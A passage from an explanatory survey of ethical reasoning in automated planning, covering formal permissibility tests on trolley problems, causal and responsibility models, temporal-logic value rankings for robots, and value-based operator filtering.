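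ETHAN has the advantage that its labels can come from any source, such as a route planner, a simulator or a person, and the source doesn't have to describe the world in fluents and operators. A label can also record a broken promise without a fluent to store the promise. The proof remains manageable because it covers only the choice of plan and not the planning or learning systems, which are difficult to verify.

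Because the planner supplies only labels, the agent can give a less detailed explanation of its choice. It can report that the road was better than the field with power lines because the field endangered objects on the ground, but it can't explain why the field endangered them. An ethical rule at least includes the condition that triggered it, and an engineer who doubts that condition can change it.

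## Judging a plan by what it causes and intends

Two plans can harm the same number of people and still differ morally, because one uses the harm to reach its goal and the other causes it only as a side effect. An ETHAN agent would receive the label "harms people" for both plans and treat them alike. Lindner and colleagues point out this gap in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*. Their framework has no such labels. A person assigns utilities to outcomes and actions, and a program determines what a plan causes by rerunning it with parts left out. They presented a first version at a workshop in 2018, and Lindner's list, *Felix Lindner Publications*, includes a 2020 journal version, *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*.

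### Trolleys as planning problems

The paper's examples are two versions of the trolley problem. In the classical version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever that sends it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley. Either action saves five people and kills one, but many people accept pulling the lever and reject pushing the man.

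A trolley moves without any help from the agent, which ordinary classical planning cannot represent. Lindner and colleagues therefore add exogenous actions, which happen at fixed times whenever their preconditions hold. The footbridge version needs one ordinary action and one exogenous action:

| Action | Who or what performs it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| push | the agent, if the man is on the bridge | `man` becomes deadOnTrack |
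| advance | the trolley, at time 1 | if `man` is still onBridge, `men` becomes dead |

At the start, the man is on the bridge and the five are alive. The goal is `men = alive`. If the agent pushes at time 0, the condition in `advance` fails and the five survive.

The modeller assigns a utility to each fact, meaning a fluent with a particular value, and to each of the agent's actions. In the bridge version of the trolley problem, the survival of the five people has a utility of 5 and their death −5. The survival of the man on the bridge has a utility of 1 and his death −1. Pushing him itself also has a utility of −1, because the framework allows an act to be wrong regardless of its effects. In the lever version, the deaths have the same utilities, but pulling the lever has a utility of 0.

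To determine what a plan caused, the program has to work out what would have happened without some of its actions. Leaving out one action often makes later ones impossible, and an ordinary planner would then reject the whole sequence. In these hypothetical runs, the program instead skips any action whose preconditions fail and continues with the rest.

### Bad acts, bad outcomes and caused harm

The deontological test depends only on the actions in the plan. A plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ is permissible if and only if *u*(*a*ᵢ) ≥ 0 for every *i*. Pulling the lever passes this test, but pushing the man fails.

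The utilitarian test depends only on a plan's final state *s*ₙ, which must satisfy *u*(*s*ₙ) ≥ *u*(*s*′) for every reachable state *s*′. In both dilemmas, saving the five gives a utility of 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4, so the agent must pull the lever in one and push the man in the other.

The do-no-harm principle forbids the agent to cause harm. Call a fact bad if its utility is negative. A plan π is permissible if and only if every bad fact in its final state also holds at the end of every plan π′ that results from replacing some of π's actions with the empty action. In other words, the harm would have happened whatever parts of the plan the agent had left out. Pulling and pushing both fail, because the one man survives if the agent leaves them out. Doing nothing passes, since it contains no actions to leave out. (Strictly, doing nothing is not a plan here because it misses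 the goal, but Lindner and colleagues apply their tests to it anyway.)

A stricter version takes its name from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which also forbids a robot to let avoidable harm happen. A plan passes the Asimovian test only if no alternative would have avoided any of the bad facts in its final state. Every plan that passes this test also passes do-no-harm, because leaving out part of a plan is one kind of alternative. No plan passes in the trolley dilemmas, because somebody dies whatever the agent does, and the agent could have prevented each individual death. A robot with only this principle would need some other way to decide.

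Do-no-harm applies only to harms that remain at the end of a plan, so a robot may injure someone if it heals the injury before then. It may not heal an existing injury and then inflict it again, even though the person ends up no worse than at the start. An earlier proposal by Weld and Etzioni permits this second case because the injury was there from the beginning. To forbid temporary injuries too, a modeller can add a fluent that becomes true when the injury happens and stays true, as `lied` does in the hospital model.

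### Means and side effects

Many people who accept pulling the lever but not pushing the man off the bridge would say that the push uses him as a means. A program needs a definition of "means" to apply this distinction. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) formalised the principle in a logic of obligation, belief and events, and sketched how to apply it to planning. As Lindner and colleagues quote its definition, one effect is a means to another if some action requires the first and a later action produces the second.

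Lindner and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot that serves tea. The robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, then serves Bob and then Alice. Serving Bob requires that he wants tea, and serving Alice comes later, so under the definition, Bob's wish for tea is a means to Alice's having tea. This is clearly wrong, because Alice would have got her tea even if Bob had not wanted any.

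Under their proposed direct test, a fact *f* is a means to a goal fact *g* if *g* holds at the end of the plan but no longer holds when *f* is removed from the effects of some of the actions. The actions themselves stay in the plan. If Bob's wish is no longer an effect of the announcement, the robot skips serving Bob but still serves Alice, so his wish is a means to his tea but not to hers.

The do-no-instrumental-harm principle forbids any plan in which a bad fact in the final state is a means to a goal fact. In the footbridge case, deleting the effect `man = deadOnTrack` leaves the man on the bridge, and the trolley kills the five. His death is therefore a means to saving them, so pushing him is impermissible. In the lever case, deleting the death of the man on the sidetrack doesn't affect the five, who are safe as soon as the trolley turns. His death is a side effect, so pulling the lever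 is permissible.

This principle can forbid a plan that do-no-harm permits, because do-no-harm tests a plan by removing actions, while this principle removes individual effects. In the paper's counterexample, an action has two effects, *p* and a harm *h*. Afterwards, an exogenous event achieves the goal if *p* and *h* are both true or both false, and then makes *h* true regardless. Removing the action does not avoid the harm, so do-no-harm permits the plan. Removing only *h* from the action's effects makes the goal fail, so the harm counts as a means and this principle forbids the plan.

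The principle of double effect combines several of these tests. A plan is permissible if and only if it meets five conditions:

1. It passes the deontological test.
2. At least one goal fact is good.
3. No goal fact is bad.
4. It passes the do-no-instrumental-harm test.
5. The utility of its final state is above zero.

Conditions 2 and 3 use the agent's goal to represent its intentions. On the footbridge the goal is that the five people survive, so both conditions hold, and the final utility of 4 satisfies condition 5. But pushing fails condition 1, because the act is bad in itself, and condition 4, because the death is a means to the goal. Pulling the lever meets all five conditions.

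| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing (either dilemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | permissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Utilitarianism | permissible | permissible | impermissible |
| Do no harm | impermissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Asimovian | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Do no instrumental harm | permissible | impermissible | permissible |
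| Double effect | permissible | impermissible | impermissible |

Doing nothing violates the principle of double effect because it ends with a utility of −4. Only deontology, do-no-instrumental-harm and double effect match the common reaction to the two dilemmas, and deontology does so only because the modeller marked pushing as bad.

The formal version of double effect has some odd results outside the trolley cases. If a robot fetches a cup and nobody gives the cup's arrival a positive utility, condition 2 fails and the harmless errand is impermissible. Condition 5 uses the total utility of the final state rather than the difference the plan makes. If a second accident, which the bystander can't affect, kills ten people at −1 each, pulling the lever ends at 4 − 10 = −6, so the principle forbids saving the five.

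The test for means also depends heavily on how finely the modeller describes the world. In the footbridge model, the man's death and his blocking the track are a single fact. A modeller could instead separate them, so that pushing puts the man on the track and the trolley then kills him. Deleting his death would then leave his body in the trolley's path and the five would still survive, so his death would count as a side effect rather than a means. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness.

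The hospital dilemma shows the same weakness. Presenting identity B opens the barrier and makes `lied` true. If the second effect is deleted, the barrier still opens and the vehicle still arrives, so the lie counts as a side effect. Most people would say that the vehicle lied in order to get through. The formal test misses this because it can only find causal links that are in the model. To add the missing link, the modeller could make presenting B deceive the toll operator and add an exogenous action that opens the barrier if the operator is deceived.

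### Why harm is hard to check

A program can check whether a plan satisfies the deontological test by reading through it once. The utilitarian and Asimovian tests are PSPACE-complete, as hard in the worst case as planning itself, because the program must show that no better alternative exists.

The other three principles are co-NP-complete to check. When a plan causes avoidable harm, the list of actions to leave out is a short proof that a program can confirm in one run. Showing that a plan causes no avoidable harm requires ruling out every such list, and every known method of doing this can take exponentially long.

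For a single action, the program needs only one hypothetical run. But leaving out different combinations of actions from a plan of *n* actions gives 2ⁿ versions, including the original. That is 16 for the four-action trip along the highway and more than a billion for a plan with 30 actions.

A test that deletes parts of a plan to see what changes can miss a cause if it deletes them only one at a time or only all at once. Suppose a plan makes an object visible by switching on a lamp and lighting a candle. The light in the room is the means, but the object stays visible if either source is deleted, so the test has to delete both. If a plan instead presses a toggle switch twice, the lamp ends up the same as it would after no presses, so only deleting one press changes the result. The same problem arises with harms when the robot heals an injury and then inflicts it again, because the person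 is still injured if the whole plan is deleted but well if only the last action is.

The proof of hardness turns a famous hard problem into a do-no-harm check. The problem, 3SAT, asks whether someone can choose true or false for each of a list of variables so that every clause in a second list holds. Each clause offers three alternatives, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". In the matching plan, the first actions each make one variable true and the next ones record which clauses hold. One action then removes a harm if all the clauses hold, and a final action brings the harm back. Leaving out some of the first actions leaves those variables false, so choosing what to leave out means choosing values for the variables. Parts of the plan can be left out to avoid the harm exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution. (In the printed proof no action removes the harm, which is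 presumably a misprint.)

These are worst cases, and short plans are easy to check. Finding a permissible plan is a separate task. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018), a student project supervised by Lindner and Mattmüller, evaluates several ways to generate plans that satisfy the do-no-harm principle.

### Separating what happens from what is good and what is right

All the tests above use the same utility function to define both what is bad and how bad it is. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) split the moral part of the model further in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*. They object to programs that forbid intentional killing and also specify which actions are intentional killings, because the programmer has then done the moral reasoning.

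Their framework, written in answer set programming, has four modules:

- The action model works out which events occur and which fluents hold at each moment.
- The causal model traces which events led to which others.
- The model of the Good says which events are good or bad, and by how much.
- The model of the Right applies an ethical theory to the results and returns "permissible" or "impermissible" for each action.

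The first two modules contain no ethics. A designer can replace one module without changing the others to see what each assumption contributes.

Berreby and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who has three experimental treatments for a disease, each with a different outcome for 100 patients. One treatment, Gamma, cures 50 patients and kills 30, and 30 of the cures depend on organ transplants from the patients who die.

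| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Score if helping is good | Score if respecting the right to life is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

In the first theory of the Good, a patient's cure counts in a plan's favor and a patient's death counts against it. Act utilitarianism then permits only Gamma. In the second theory, an event that affects people is good if it doesn't violate their right to life, so each patient whom the treatment leaves unchanged also adds a point. Act utilitarianism now permits only Alpha. The facts and the theory of the Right are the same in both cases, so we can predict very little about what a machine will do from knowing only that it is "utilitarian".

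Double effect forbids Gamma under both theories because the deaths lead to cures. It permits Beta under both theories, but it permits Alpha only under the second, because Alpha's harms outweigh its benefits under the first.

The causal model follows a chain of causes through the plan without rerunning it. An event causes a fluent if it makes the fluent true, and the fluent causes the next event if it is one of that event's preconditions. This is much simpler than trying every subset of a plan, but it counts the lamp and the candle as causes of the light even if neither made a difference. The double-effect rule is also crude about intention. It forbids an action if a bad effect leads to any good one, so it treats a doctor who counted on the transplants the same as one who never thought of them.

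### Omissions and degrees of responsibility

The 2017 framework evaluates one action at a time. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) extends it to plans and treats omissions as events with causal consequences. Someone who could switch off a light and doesn't is a cause of its staying on. An agent that does nothing can therefore now be at fault under do-no-harm. If a bystander lets a child drown, the death can be traced to the bystander's omission.

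The framework distinguishes four causal relations. An event can *cause* or *prevent* something that happens automatically, and it can *enable* or *exclude* somebody's choice. If John harms Sam, he causes the harm. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John only enables Pat's action. Legal theorists disagree on whether an accomplice like John also causes the harm. In this framework, the disagreement is over whether to add one rule, which lets causation pass through another person's choice.

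Four further tests compare what happened with other ways the story could have gone. In one example, Paul finds an injured driver after a crash. He gives first aid, takes the driver to safety and calls for help, and the driver recovers fully. Applied to the call, the tests work as follows:

| Test | Question | Answer for Paul's call |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual validity | If only the call had been missing, would the driver have failed to recover fully? | Yes, the recovery would have been partial. |
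| Cruciality | Was the call the only way to a full recovery? | No, muscle rehabilitation could have achieved it later. |
| Extrinsic necessity | Would a full recovery have happened without the call, whatever anyone did? | No. |
| Elicited necessity | Did the call make a full recovery unavoidable? | Yes, no later choice in the model could stop it. |

Except in the first test, the program must generate every combination of later choices, so the number of simulations can again grow exponentially. The result is more detailed than "caused" or "not caused". For example, the third test identifies cases where a driver hits a jaywalker whom another car would certainly have hit a moment later, and the driver may deserve less blame for that reason. This does not settle the moral question, because, as Berreby and colleagues observe, a mob member who commits a murder is no less guilty because another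 member would have done it instead.

Berreby and colleagues leave intention implicit in this framework. They also leave to future work the cases in which several sufficient causes are present at once or one cause replaces another. Lindner and colleagues have to search through subsets because of these cases.

### Harm as a means in ethical rules

An ethical rule cannot identify a harm as a means by itself, because that depends on what would have happened without the harm.

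In a variant of the lever dilemma by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, the sidetrack loops back to the five people, so the trolley would reach them from the other side if it did not hit the one man and stop. The bystander still pulls the lever, and the final state is still one man dead and five people alive. Rules triggered by `pull` and rules about the final state therefore attach the same features in both versions. But in the loop, the five survive only because the trolley hits the man. If the model treats his being hit and his death as one fact, the test for means forbids pulling the lever in the loop and permits it on the ordinary sidetrack.

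A rule designer can separate the two versions by adding a fluent, `track_loops`, and a rule that attaches "kills as a means" when the agent pulls the lever and this fluent is true. For a different layout, such as a loop with a gap, the designer has to work out the causal links again and revise the rule.

The two approaches could also work together. A program could run the test for means on each finished plan and attach "uses a harm" or "harms as a side effect" according to the result. An agent like ETHAN, which accepts labels from any source, could then rank the plans. The labels would follow from the causal model, so people would not have to take them on trust. But each label exists only once the plan is complete, so it cannot guide the search as compiled rules do.

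### Explaining a robot's principle

Verdicts like those in the trolley table can be explained by identifying the particular actions or facts that make a plan fail a test. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) uses such explanations to let people question a robot's plan under deontology, utilitarianism and do-no-harm.

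Under a simplified definition of causing harm, a plan causes a bad fact if the fact holds at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. A program can check this in one pass, without going through subsets. However, an action then counts as a cause even if it only repeats a harm that was already there.

The simpler definition also makes it easy to force a planner to obey a principle. For deontology, the compilation deletes every bad action from the model. For do-no-harm, it adds a fluent for each bad fact that records whether an action produced it, and extends the goal so that no such harm may remain. Utilitarianism takes much more work because there can be many final states to try, more than a million with just twenty true-or-false fluents. The program runs the planner on the best conceivable final state, then the next best, and continues until the planner can reach one. If that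 state does not include the goal, no plan is permissible.

An explanation lists the reasons for a verdict. If a plan contains two bad actions, either is sufficient to make it impermissible under deontology, so the plan would still be impermissible if only one were removed, and the program can report both. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020), an earlier paper on the approach, gives an example in which the badness of lying is both a sufficient and a necessary reason, so a user knows that removing the lie would make the plan permissible.

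Users can also ask why the robot chose one plan rather than another. Suppose a planning system that follows the do-no-harm principle recommends that a railway conductor leave the lever alone, and the conductor asks why it did not choose to pull the lever. The system searches for a plan that includes pulling and satisfies the principle. It finds none, so it drops the principle, finds a plan that includes pulling, and compares the reasons. Its explanation is that refraining is permissible because it does not cause the five deaths, while pulling is impermissible because it causes the one death. If the conductor is not satisfied, they can ask again under utilitarianism.

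Krarup and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people understand a robot's principle. They recruited 300 people online and excluded those who took less than three minutes or more than 30, which left 245 (though the group sizes in the paper add up to 242). Each participant read the lever dilemma and a robot's judgement, with an explanation based on one of the three principles. About half saw an explanation only for the verdict on pulling the lever, and the rest also saw one for the verdict on leaving it alone. Everyone then read the footbridge dilemma and rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four judgements: that pushing is ethical, that refraining is, that both are, or that neither is.

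The predictions depended strongly on the principle. Compared with people who had read either of the other two explanations, people who had read the utilitarian one thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing and less likely to approve of refraining. These differences were all statistically significant. Both the deontological and the utilitarian robot said that pulling the lever was permissible, so participants must have used the robot's reasons, and not just its verdict, to make their predictions.

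This is good evidence that people can tell a utilitarian robot from a non-utilitarian one, but it doesn't show that they can tell deontology from do-no-harm. Both of those principles forbid pushing the man and permit refraining, so the correct prediction is the same for both. Participants also had to work out for themselves that the deontological robot would consider pushing a man inherently bad, because its explanation was only that pulling a lever is not inherently bad.

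Mentioning the alternative made no statistically significant difference. It may have misled those who read the longer deontological explanation. They were somewhat more inclined to predict that the robot would approve of neither option on the footbridge (*p* = 0.07), although they had read that doing nothing is not inherently bad. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may make such comparisons without help, or that the short explanations already contained enough information.

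The study covers one pair of dilemmas, each with a single decision. Krarup and colleagues expect that a robot may also have to explain the principle itself when that principle has several conditions, as double effect does.

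## Moral values written as temporal formulas

Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm test counts only harms that remain in the final state, so a robot that injures someone and heals the injury before its plan ends still passes. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022), Grandi, Lorini and colleagues instead judge a plan by its history, meaning every state it passes through. They write each moral value as a formula that the history satisfies or violates, rank the values, and look for the plan whose history does best by that ranking.

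### Formulas about a whole history

Linear temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Grandi and colleagues use a version for finite histories, which suits plans because every plan ends. Four operators are enough:

| Operator | When it holds at time *t* |
|---|---|
| X φ ("next") | there is a next state, and φ holds in it |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ holds at *t* or at some later time |
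| G φ ("always") | φ holds at *t* and at every later time |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ holds at *t* or later, and φ holds at every moment from *t* until then |

(The printed definition of G lacks a "not", so G φ would mean that φ never holds. The table gives the meaning that the examples need.)

A plan satisfies a value if the formula holds at time 0. Many values have the form G φ (φ always holds) or F φ (φ holds at some point). "No human may come to harm" becomes G ¬harmed, and Grandi and colleagues give "the dog should be taken for a walk" as an example of a value with F. Other values combine operators. "If the weather is cold, close external doors immediately after opening them" could be written as G((cold ∧ door_open) → X ¬door_open), where X refers to the next time step.

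In the hospital dilemma, the three moral considerations become G ¬lied, G ¬has_fine and F(at = highway). The last formula makes the fluent `took_highway` unnecessary, because the history already shows whether the vehicle was ever on the highway. The fluent `lied` is still necessary because formulas in the 2022 framework can mention fluents but not actions, and without `lied` and `has_fine`, presenting either identity would lead to the same state.

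### Conflicts and ranked values

No plan in the hospital dilemma satisfies all three formulas. Grandi and colleagues call this a moral conflict, even if some of the values are not strictly moral. Some conflicts depend on the initial state. If the toll barrier were already open, the vehicle could drive through without a fine or a lie. Others occur in every possible world, such as the conflict between "the door is always open" and "the door is closed at some point".

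An agent in a moral conflict has to give up at least one value. Grandi and colleagues show that giving up as few values as possible is not enough. Suppose a robot can satisfy either "do not kill humans" or "do not leave the door open", but not both. It gives up one value either way, so counting values gives it no reason to prefer leaving the door open. If punctuality were a third value and killing someone helped the robot arrive on time, it would give up fewer values by killing than by leaving the door open.

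They therefore divide the values into sets (Ω₁, Ω₂, …, Ω*ₘ*), with the most important in Ω₁. The planner compares two plans on Ω₁ first and moves to the next set only if they tie. There are two ways to compare plans within a set:

- In the quantitative ordering, the plan that satisfies more values is better.
- In the qualitative ordering, a plan is better only if it satisfies every value that the other plan satisfies and at least one more.

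Under the qualitative ordering, two plans are incomparable if each satisfies a value in the same set that the other violates, and they satisfy the same values in all higher sets. Values in lower sets do not change this. Incomparability is useful when a designer cannot decide whether avoiding a fine matters more than arriving promptly. If G ¬lied is in Ω₁ and the other two formulas are in Ω₂, the plan that involves lying ranks below the other two. The side road and the highway with the fine are incomparable, so the planner can return both. Bienvenu and colleagues' preference language LPP has the same temporal operators, but it does not allow plans to be incomparable.

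The designer still has to make some judgements to use the sets. In this example, the designer must rank honesty above promptness, even if they are sure only that a lie is worse than a fine.

### Desires and the morality level

Grandi and colleagues treat the robot's goals as desires and give them their own set of formulas, Ω*_D*. The morality level μ is this set's position in the ranking of values. A low level puts desires near the top, and the highest level, *m* + 1, puts them below every value.

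In one example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds people standing in its way. It can ask them to move and then wait, which delays it, or sound a loud air horn, which annoys them and is dangerous near an operating theatre. Once the way is clear, the robot can move to its destination. Its first value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. Its desires are to arrive and to arrive without delay.

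| Formula | Ask, then move | Horn, then move | Horn near the theatre, then move |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬dangerous (Ω₁) | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| G ¬annoyed (Ω₂) | satisfied | violated | violated |
| F destination (Ω*_D*) | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| F(destination ∧ ¬delayed) (Ω*_D*) | violated | satisfied | satisfied |

The morality level then determines which plan the robot chooses:

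| Level | Order of importance | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | safety, courtesy, desires | ask | ask |
| 2 | safety, desires, courtesy | horn | ask |
| 1 | desires, safety, courtesy | horn | horn |

Level 3 suits a routine delivery between storage areas, and level 2 an urgent delivery to an operation in progress. Grandi and colleagues recommend excluding level 1 for this robot so that a delivery can never override safety.

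"Morality level" is an odd name for this setting, because a robot rushing blood to a patient in surgery has a good moral reason to be rude, yet its morality level is lower than on a routine trip. A designer could instead write that reason as a value, urgent → F(destination ∧ ¬delayed), and rank it between safety and courtesy. On a routine trip this formula holds automatically, and on an urgent one it favours using the horn. This would remove the need to change the ranking before each delivery, but someone would have to set the fluent `urgent` correctly.

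Treating goals as desires has a clearer advantage. In classical planning, every plan has to reach the goal, so even a planner with ethical rules chooses a lie if that is the only way to get to the hospital. If "reach the hospital" is instead a desire ranked below honesty, the planner keeps the vehicle at home. A designer who prefers the lie can rank the desire above honesty.

### Comparing plans and finding the best one

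To compare two plans, a program runs each one, records the states and checks every formula against the record. Grandi and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time, so the work grows moderately with the size of the problem. Checking for caused harm is harder because it also requires working out what would have happened without parts of the plan.

Showing that no better plan exists is much harder. This problem is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether a situation is a moral conflict. The algorithm in the proof goes through every plan up to a given length, keeping only two in memory at a time. This takes little memory but can take a long time, since seven operators already give more than 280 million sequences of ten actions. Ordinary planning is also PSPACE-complete, so the temporal formulas do not move the problem into a harder complexity class.

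A robot could reliably choose the better of two proposed plans without knowing whether a third is better than both. Grandi and colleagues leave approximate methods and tests on robots to future work.

The choice between two plans can also be explained briefly, because it depends only on the highest set on which they differ. The blood-delivery robot could say that it asked people to move because the horn would have annoyed them, and that courtesy outranks speed on a routine delivery.

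### The order of events

Temporal formulas are most useful when a value depends on the order in which things happen. Suppose a care robot promises a patient a glass of water. It should bring the water after making the promise and before leaving the room. Grandi, Lorini and Parker, in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, allow formulas to mention actions, so the robot's duty fits in one line:

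G(do(promise) → (¬do(leave) U do(bring)))

Ethical rules can express this only if a fluent records the promise. The modeller can add `owes_water`, which the promise makes true and the delivery makes false. Two rules are then enough:

- ⟨{owes_water = true}, leave, {breaks promise}⟩
- ⟨{owes_water = true}, `final`, {breaks promise}⟩

| Order of actions | Formula | Rules that fire |
|---|---|---|
| promise, bring, leave | satisfied | none |
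| bring, promise, leave | violated | both |
| promise, leave, bring | violated | the first |
| promise, then nothing | violated | the second |

If the feature "breaks promise" counts only once per plan, the rules agree with the formula in every case. A designer who thinks a robot may put off keeping its promise as long as it stays in the room can drop the second rule. To change the formula in the same way, the designer can replace "until" with a weaker operator that also holds if the robot never leaves.

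The same method works for any formula of this logic, because a program can translate the formula into a finite automaton, which reads a history step by step and stores only which of finitely many conditions it is in. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li et al., 2023) uses such a translation for ranked temporal preferences. If a fluent stores the automaton's condition and every operator updates it, a rule about the final state can check whether the plan satisfied the formula. Rules with enough extra fluents can therefore express the same values as temporal formulas, although the formulas express history more conveniently and the automaton may be far larger than the formula.

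Ordinary planners may need some of these fluents anyway, because PDDL 3 does not allow one temporal operator inside another, as Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) point out in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*. A planner could accept G ¬lied as a preference, but not the promise formula, which has "until" inside "always".

Mentioning actions directly also avoids a problem with G ¬lied, which every plan would violate if the agent lied before the trip. The formula G ¬do(present_toll_id(B)) applies only to lies told during the trip.

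Neither formula depends on how often the vehicle lies. So on the highway with three tolls, a vehicle that has to lie at the first would also lie at the other two to avoid a fine, as it would under ethical rules that count each feature once. The designer can fix this by adding "at most one lie" and "at most two lies" as separate values. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is less suited to values that a plan can satisfy to different degrees.

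### When other agents also act

*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* extends the framework to several agents who share the same ranked values. In its main example, a childcare robot distributes toys between two children, Adam and Beth. The most important value is that each child ends up with at least one toy. The second is that nobody takes a toy from anyone else, and the third is that both children end up with the same number of toys.

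If a central planner controls everyone, their joint plan has a single history, and the planner can compare joint plans as before. With two toys, the robot gives one to each child and satisfies every value. With one toy, the values conflict, and the robot gives it to one of the children. If the first and third values in the ranking are swapped, the robot keeps the toy, since two children with no toys are equal. Philosophers who object to equality because it can favor such outcomes call this the levelling-down objection.

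Without a central planner, the robot does not know what the others will do, so each of its plans has many possible histories. An optimistic agent compares plans by their best possible histories, and a pessimistic agent compares them by their worst. Both methods can fail to distinguish a good plan from a bad one.

Suppose several agents want a bin to be empty. An optimistic agent judges emptying it and doing nothing equally good, because in the best case another agent empties it. Pessimism fails in the example with the toys because every plan has the same worst case. Whatever the robot plans, Adam could block each of its moves by trying to move the same toy at the same moment, while Beth moves toys around in the worst possible way. A pessimistic robot therefore has no reason not to take a child's toy.

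Grandi and colleagues therefore add two kinds of blame that an agent can anticipate before it acts:

- A plan makes the agent *actively* blameworthy if it guarantees that a value fails whatever the others do, although some joint plan would have satisfied the value.
- It makes the agent *passively* blameworthy if, for some choice by the others, the value fails and the agent could have prevented this by acting differently.

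An agent that leaves the bin alone risks passive blame, because perhaps nobody else will empty it. A robot that takes a toy incurs both kinds of blame. In both examples, comparing the plans by blame shows which is better, where comparing them by optimism or pessimism shows no difference. The paper does not define a complete ordering of plans by blame, and it proves that even checking for one kind of blame is PSPACE-complete.

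### Coordination through avoiding blame

Agents that avoid blame can sometimes cooperate without communicating. Parker and colleagues prove that if no agent's plan carries a risk of passive responsibility for missing a shared goal, the agents reach that goal whenever it is reachable. In the bin example, every agent plans to empty the bin, so it gets emptied, though most agents waste their effort.

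The theorem applies only if every agent has a plan without this risk, and such a plan may be useless. In the paper's example, an autonomous vehicle approaches a junction and does not know whether a second vehicle has already crossed. If both move at the same moment, they collide. Plans are fixed sequences of actions, so the vehicle cannot look first and then decide. Whenever it plans to move, the other vehicle might move too, and waiting would have prevented the collision. The only plan without risk of blame for a collision is to wait forever. If both vehicles do this, they never collide, but neither crosses, and each is actively responsible for its own failure to cross.

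Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, extend the idea to several ranked values and to strategies, which can react to what others have done. They also allow excuses. In one example, a cleaning robot has two tasks and must choose between two strategies. Depending on how a customer behaves, one strategy completes both tasks and the other completes neither. Whichever strategy the robot chooses, the other may turn out to have been better. It seems unfair to blame the robot for this, because it could not predict the customer's behaviour.

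The robot has an excuse for not choosing an alternative if and only if its own strategy would have done better for at least one choice by the others. The paper also considers a stronger excuse, which requires the chosen strategy's possible advantage over the alternative to be at least as large as the alternative's possible advantage over it. But this standard can favour one strategy over a second, the second over a third and the third over the first, so it cannot guide a choice.

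The main results connect blame to regret and dominance, two established ideas in decision theory. A strategy minimises the worst passive responsibility an agent can face exactly when it minimises the agent's worst regret, the gap between what happened and what the agent could have achieved given the others' choices. It minimises responsibility without an excuse exactly when no other strategy dominates it by doing at least as well in every case and better in some.

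An agent that avoids blame behaves like one that follows these criteria, but it can explain its choice in terms of values. Instead of reporting a regret of 0.8 against 0.4, a robot could explain that either strategy might leave the plants dry when it could have watered them, but that the one it chose would at least get the bins emptied. These methods still treat every possible choice by the other agents as equally relevant. The possibility that the other vehicle will move at the wrong moment counts against crossing the junction, however unlikely it is.

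### Values as a filter on operators

A planner can also apply values before it compares any plans, by removing the operators whose effects are unacceptable. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) does this in STRIPS, a planning formalism from 1971 that describes each operator by the facts it requires, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false.

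Each agent has a threshold for every value, such as honesty or privacy, and a rating of every proposition on every value. A proposition is acceptable if its ratings reach the agent's thresholds for all the values relevant to it. The agent may use an operator only if everything the operator makes true is acceptable.

In the paper's example, the thresholds are 2 for value P and 1 for value Q. Proposition *p*₁ is rated 1 on P and 2 on Q, so it fails because of P even though it exceeds the threshold for Q. The other three propositions pass. At the start, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are true, and the goal is *p*₄.

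| Operator | Needs | Makes true | Makes false | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | *p*₁, *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₁ | yes |
| O2 | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | nothing | yes |
| O3 | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | nothing | yes |
| O3′ | *p*₃ | *p*₁, *p*₄ | nothing | no |

Two plans remain, O1 followed by O3 and O2 followed by O3. The first removes the unacceptable *p*₁. The second leaves it in place, which the filter allows because it only prevents an agent from making bad facts true. Wyner and colleagues also define a stricter filter, which requires an operator to remove any unacceptable fact it needs. O2 does not need *p*₁, so the second plan passes this filter too. A small program in the logic language Prolog finds the same two plans, and still finds only these two when O3′ is added.

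Wyner and colleagues describe their approach as satisficing consequentialism, the view that an agent may choose consequences that are good enough even if better ones are available. Suppose that in the hospital dilemma `lied` falls below the honesty threshold and everything else passes. The filter removes `present_toll_id(B)` and leaves the side road and the highway with the fine. Both are good enough, so the framework does not choose between them.

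The filter treats the lie itself more like a deontological prohibition. Each proposition has to pass alone, so nothing good about the highway can make up for the lie. The rating of `lied` is also the same on every trip, so an emergency does not change the result. To permit a lie that saves a patient, the designer would have to add a separate proposition for lying in an emergency and an operator that makes it true.

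## Norms that require or forbid conduct

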